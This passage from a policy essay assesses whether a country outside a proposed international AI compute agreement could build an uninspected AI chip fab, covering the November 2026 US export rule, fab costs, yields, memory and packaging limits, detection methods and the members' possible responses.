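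Pax Silica's working groups would not stop a member from hosting a fab that refused inspection. A separate declaration under the initiative even runs counter to a compute agreement. It commits the nearly three dozen countries that signed it to pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026).

Some observers expect the group to become stricter. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that some have called it a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints in the chip supply chain, though the US State Department has always presented it as more about AI than chips. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), published in China's Science and Technology Daily, calls it an "exclusive small circle". The group includes most of the governments that could deny a consortium chipmaking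 machines or memory, as well as two of the most likely host countries. If those governments wanted a compute agreement, they could begin negotiating its supply rules within the group.

### The US rule of November 2026

American officials don't treat membership of Pax Silica as proof that a country is a safe destination. The November rule requires licences for AI chips going to Singapore, a founding signatory, as well as Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) says these countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Buyers are exempt if they or their ultimate parents are headquartered in the United States and the seller files reports. Morrison Foerster adds that the rule restores licence requirements for some older groups of countries, which include Saudi Arabia and the UAE.

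The rule also covers data centres anywhere that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore legally train a model in Malaysia on chips that it could not import. A seller now needs a licence if it knows its chips will help provide such a company with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each calculation.

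An H100 scores about 15,800 on this measure, so the threshold equals the combined score of about 760 H100s. Running at half their peak speed, that many chips would pass the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 operations in just over two weeks. The American threshold may be low enough to keep Chinese companies from training the largest models abroad, but a strict compute agreement would need a much lower one.

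Another part of the rule deals with companies that order chips from foreign fabs. A fab or packaging company that makes processors at 16 nanometres or below must presume they are controlled AI chips. It used to have three ways to show otherwise (이, 2026, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*). The designer could be on an American list of approved companies, the fab could check the chip itself, or an approved packaging company could confirm that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors. Only the approved list remains an option if the designer or its ultimate parent is based in one of the five countries, or in a country from the older restricted groups, which include China.

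Chinese investors could set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split an AI chip into parts small enough to pass the transistor test, and order them from a fab in South Korea or Taiwan. The H100 has 80 billion transistors, so a similar design would have to be split into at least three chips. The concern is reasonable because intermediaries have already got TSMC to make millions of dies for Huawei.

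Officials evidently worry more about front companies ordering chips than about new fabs, which makes sense because ordering a chip is much easier than making one. But blocking the easier ways to get chips makes building an independent fab relatively more attractive.

The rule also imposes costs on the five countries. *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준…중국 AI 반도체 우회 사용 차단* (박, 2026) reports that Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects it to reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asian data centres. Malaysia said in November that it was considering a law to oversee data centres and advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower status in the American export system. Members of a compute agreement could use similar threats against a non-member state that hosts a chip plant.

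### What the consortium would need

The table lists the main requirements and their rough costs. The last column includes only governments that could block supplies through export rules or pressure on their companies.

| Requirement | Rough cost or time | Who could refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Several billion dollars for a small line, over $100 billion for a TSMC-style complex | Nobody, if the host pays |
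| Clean building, power and pure water | Two to three years | Few governments, since many contractors can do most of the work |
| Scanners | $60–80 million for immersion, over $200 million for EUV | The Netherlands, the United States, and Japan for Nikon's immersion scanners |
| Other machines, some hundreds for a full fab | Usually several million dollars each | The United States, Japan and the Netherlands, though China could supply many |
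| Parts and servicing | For as long as the fab runs | The same governments |
| Production process and experienced engineers | One to three years of work after the machines arrive | Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, though China could send people from SMIC |
| Wafers, masks and coatings | Constant deliveries | Mainly Japan |
| High-bandwidth memory | Several stacks for each processor | South Korea and the United States, though China could supply some |
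| Advanced packaging | A separate plant or a foreign contractor | Mainly Taiwan and the United States |
| Chip design and design software | Two to three years for a new design | The United States, though Chinese designs exist |

Rapidus, a Japanese company founded in August 2022, shows how long it takes to build an advanced chip plant when every supplier helps. Eight large Japanese companies provided some of the initial funding, the government committed about $11 billion by early 2025, and IBM supplied the production process. Rapidus installed its first EUV scanner in December 2024 and had a working 2-nanometre transistor in July 2025, almost three years after its founding. It aimed to start volume production in 2027. A consortium could choose an older and easier process, but it would have far less help.

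TSMC took about three and a half years from the start of construction in Arizona to volume production, even though it already had the manufacturing process and could send its own staff. Five years would therefore be fairly quick for a newcomer that had to get its machines through intermediaries.

Because the consortium needs every item in the table, the members could stop it by withholding just one that nobody else can supply. EUV scanners are the clearest example. To stop a fab that uses only immersion scanners, the members would need either China's cooperation or very effective monitoring of secondhand machines.

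### A pilot line of 100 wafers a month

Suppose the consortium overcomes these obstacles and runs a very small line of 100 wafers a month. An H100 die measures 814 square millimetres, and a 300-millimetre wafer has an area of about 70,700 square millimetres, equal to about 87 dies. A standard correction for incomplete dies around the edge removes about 23, leaving about 63 per wafer, which earlier examples rounded to 60.

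If 10% of the dies work, the line makes 100 × 63 × 0.1 = 630 processors a month. That is enough for 39 clusters of 16, the largest size allowed to go undeclared under the MIRI draft. A single cluster of 630 chips as fast as the H100 would perform 10^24 operations in about 19 days at half its peak speed.

A line without EUV would probably make a chip closer to Nvidia's A100, a 7-nanometre chip about the same size as the H100. The A100 has about a third of the H100's speed in 16-bit arithmetic, so the month's output of 630 chips would equal about 12 clusters. Those chips would take nearly four months to reach the limit, but a full year's output, about 7,600 chips, would take only ten days.

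The yield matters more than the number of wafers, and 10% may be optimistic for beginners. A simple model of yield is e^(−AD), where A is the area of the die in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. For an H100-sized die, which is 8.14 square centimetres, a 10% yield requires D to be about 0.28. At one fatal defect per square centimetre, the yield would be e^(−8.14), or about 0.03%, and the line would produce about two working processors a month.

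The consortium could get around this problem by making smaller chips. A wafer has room for about 306 dies of 200 square millimetres, and 13.5% of them would work at the same defect rate. The line would then produce about 4,100 small chips a month, with as much working silicon as about 1,000 H100s. Small chips would be harder to connect, and moving data between them would slow training somewhat. The consortium could also save some large dies by switching off the faulty parts, as Nvidia does. The members therefore could not rely on a high defect rate to protect them for long.

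### One EUV scanner and a shortage of memory

A single EUV scanner could process far more wafers than the pilot line would need. ASML rates its NXE:3800E at 220 wafers an hour, and analysts think TSMC's 5-nanometre process needs about 14 EUV exposures per wafer. The pilot line would need 1,400 exposures a month, which would take the scanner less than seven hours. If the scanner ran half the time, it could make about 79,000 exposures a month, enough for 5,700 wafers.

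The H100 has five stacks of high-bandwidth memory. The table shows how many processors different production lines would make and how many stacks those processors would need, assuming every working die is as good as an H100's.

| Line | Yield | Processors a month | Clusters of 16 | Memory stacks a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 wafers | 2% | 126 | 7 | 630 |
| 100 wafers | 10% | 630 | 39 | 3,150 |
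| 100 wafers | 50% | 3,150 | 196 | 15,750 |
| 1,000 wafers | 10% | 6,300 | 393 | 31,500 |
| 5,700 wafers (one EUV scanner) | 10% | 35,900 | 2,240 | 180,000 |
| 5,700 wafers (one EUV scanner) | 50% | 180,000 | 11,200 | 900,000 |

At a 10% yield, the AI chips made with one scanner would need over two million memory stacks a year. That is about as many as SemiAnalysis expected China's CXMT to make in 2026, and Huawei already wants more than CXMT can supply. At a 50% yield, the consortium would need more than ten million. It would therefore probably run out of memory long before it ran out of scanner time, unless a Korean or American company supplied the memory.

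The pilot line, by contrast, needs only about 38,000 stacks a year. A month's supply would fit in a few boxes, and a smuggler could take the stacks from a stockpile or remove them from discarded processors. A consortium could also use ordinary graphics memory. Nvidia's L40S uses this cheaper memory and moves data about a quarter as fast as an H100, so more of its computing power sits idle during large training runs.

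Packaging adds a similar limit. An H100's processor and memory sit on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon that connects them. One wafer yields roughly 30 interposers of this size. The pilot line would need about 20 interposer wafers a month, which a good laboratory could perhaps make on old machines. Packaging the EUV scanner's output at a 10% yield would take about 1,200 a month. Even TSMC will buy some interposers from GlobalFoundries, which expects large-scale production to start in 2028 (Combs, 2026, *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries and TSMC announce $2bn manufacturing agreement*).

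A consortium could not build a fab without suitable scanners, so controlling lithography is still the best way to stop one from starting. Once a consortium has scanners, controls on memory and packaging would do more to limit its output. A compute agreement should therefore count memory stacks as carefully as processors. The MIRI draft would allow this, since it provides for monitoring both.

### Could the members find the fab?

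A full-sized fab would be hard to hide because satellite images would show the building site years before production, and the finished plant would draw well over 100 megawatts. A pilot line, however, could fit inside an existing electronics factory or research institute and use a few megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten list fabs among the ordinary industrial sites whose steady power use makes data centres hard to pick out. Data centres and other industrial sites make fabs hard to pick out for the same reason. Electricity records might help confirm a suspicion, but they would rarely provide the first evidence of a small line.

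Purchasing records should be more useful. The line would use too few wafers and chemicals for those orders to be noticed among those of ordinary factories, but it would still need at least one of nearly every kind of machine. A company with no other fab that bought a complete set would stand out to anyone who saw all the orders. Intermediaries can spread the orders over several countries, so members would need to pool their suppliers' sales records, which companies usually keep secret. Research institutes such as Belgium's imec also buy such machines for legitimate reasons.

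Service logs could show where machines are and sometimes what they are doing, but only while the makers maintain the machines. Recruitment may give the earliest warning. Rapidus sent about 150 engineers to New York State to learn IBM's process, and a secret fab would need a similar number of people who had done the work before. If dozens of process engineers left TSMC or Samsung for the same little-known employer, their old colleagues would probably notice. Outsiders would find it much harder to track engineers leaving SMIC.

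Koopmanschap and Barten judge that covert fabs can't make frontier AI chips today because the necessary plants are too large and complex. They expect this to hold for the next few years and to change later as algorithms improve, but they don't estimate when, or how small a useful fab could become. Their judgement covers only frontier chips, but older chips would be enough to break the MIRI limit.

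A rough calculation suggests that the change could come fairly soon. If the computing needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then three years from now 23 processors could do what takes 630 today. At a 10% yield, four wafers would supply them. The pilot line would be no easier to build, but the consortium could get enough chips by running it for a month and then shutting it down.

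Finding the chips afterwards would be harder than finding the fab. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites can reliably detect data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. The pilot line would need well over a year to make that many chips. In the test they cite, a program that searched satellite images for data centres found all those above 10 megawatts and missed all four below it. They stress that this is a single analysis based on public information, and intelligence agencies may do better.

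### Hidden fabs and open ones

A chip plant in the UAE or India would almost certainly be publicly known, because its owners would want customers, loans and experienced foreign staff, and the government would want recognition for the project. If the host refused inspections, members would know where the plant was and roughly how much it could make, but not what it was making.

They could still estimate the worst case. They would know from sales records which scanners the fab had, and could multiply the possible exposures by the likely yield, as in the examples above. For a fab that really made car chips, this estimate would be alarmingly high but wouldn't reflect what the fab produced. The host could settle the matter by letting inspectors count the wafers, so a refusal would be some evidence against it, although governments also refuse inspections to protect trade secrets or military chips.

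A hidden fab is more dangerous than an open one once it works, but it needs a supplier that will keep it secret. The Gulf states, India and Malaysia depend on suppliers that would have to report them. Over the next decade, only China seems likely to be able to equip a secret fab mostly on its own, and it would have little reason to build one in another country.

The most likely way for one of these hosts to get an uninspected AI chip fab is therefore for members to build it. Suppose TSMC had accepted the UAE's offer in 2025 and production began in 2030. If the UAE then stayed out of an agreement that started in 2031, it would have a working fab, trained local staff and perhaps several years of spare parts. American oversight would last only as long as both governments wanted it. Members could reduce this danger now by approving such projects only if the host grants a permanent right of inspection,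 with software keys that expire if the host withdraws that right.

### Why a host might stay out

Some governments would stay out of the agreement to attract AI companies that found its limits too strict, or to build AI for their own armies. Trade bans would work much better against the commercial motive than the military one, as Barrett's argument implies.

Others would object on principle. India has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory for letting five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbidding them to everyone else. An agreement that gave the United States and China a veto over the sale of chipmaking machines would invite the same complaint. India also remembers earlier refusals. After the United States restricted Indian access to supercomputers in the 1980s, India set up its own programme and completed the PARAM 8000 in 1991.

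The development argument is stronger for chips than for weapons. A fab trains engineers and draws in suppliers, and Taiwan and South Korea became rich partly by entering this industry late with government help. Members that already have fabs would be asking poorer countries not to follow them. Members could reasonably answer that the ban covers only AI chips, which are a small share of all chips made. But the fabs that make AI chips are the most advanced ones, and those earn the highest profits.

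A government may agree to host a plant that many of its citizens oppose. Tens of thousands of people in the Philippines protested against a proposed Pax Silica technology hub the size of about 3,000 football fields, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). A future government could expel the foreign partners, or keep the plant and end the inspections, so members should not rely too heavily on the goodwill of the government that signs the first contract.

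For most hosts, though, a fab is a poor way to get computing power. Reuters reported in May 2025 that a preliminary American deal would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. The pilot line would make about 7,600 a year, which the UAE could import in less than six days at the maximum rate. A government that can buy chips has little reason to build such a line unless it expects to lose access to chips or wants to use them without supervision.

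### What the members could do about it

Refusing to sell chipmaking machines is the cheapest measure, and it works best before construction starts. Suppose a commercial investor is considering putting $20 billion into a fab that will be worth $30 billion if it runs freely and nothing if members cut off its supplies. If the chance of a cutoff is one in three, the fab's expected value is $20 billion and the investor only breaks even. A credible threat of a cutoff would probably deter TSMC or Samsung, which would also risk their business elsewhere. It would deter a state fund less, since its government may want the chips for reasons other than profit.

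Refusing parts and servicing to a running fab takes effect slowly, so members might also sanction its owners. They could freeze the billions of dollars that Mubadala has in member states, which the UAE would not want to lose. But sanctions on Mubadala could disrupt GlobalFoundries, which TSMC is counting on for interposers and in which the US government is becoming a shareholder. The American affiliates rule, which could extend such restrictions to Mubadala's subsidiaries, is also still suspended.

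Members could instead offer the host supervised chips, in a data centre where inspectors can see what is running. This would cost them little if the host paid for the chips, and it would give an honest government most of what it wanted. They could also help with a fab for older chips, which the MIRI draft would allow if the members authorised and tracked the machines. But if the offers were too generous, other countries might threaten to build fabs to get them. Offering the same terms to every state that accepts inspections, whether or not it has a fab project, would mostly remove that temptation.

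A host could still refuse because it does not want foreigners to see or switch off its computers. Members might reduce that worry by letting the host choose inspectors from neutral countries and by promising not to cut off the chips without proof of a violation. They could not remove the worry entirely, because the purpose of the offer is to keep the computers under supervision.

The last option is force. Members could destroy a fab while it was still empty, but once it was running, an attack could kill foreign engineers, some of them from member states. An attack might not end the project either. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, before it had begun operating, and Iraq then put far more money and people into a secret programme to enrich uranium. A host that lost a fab this way would have good reason to build the next one in secret.
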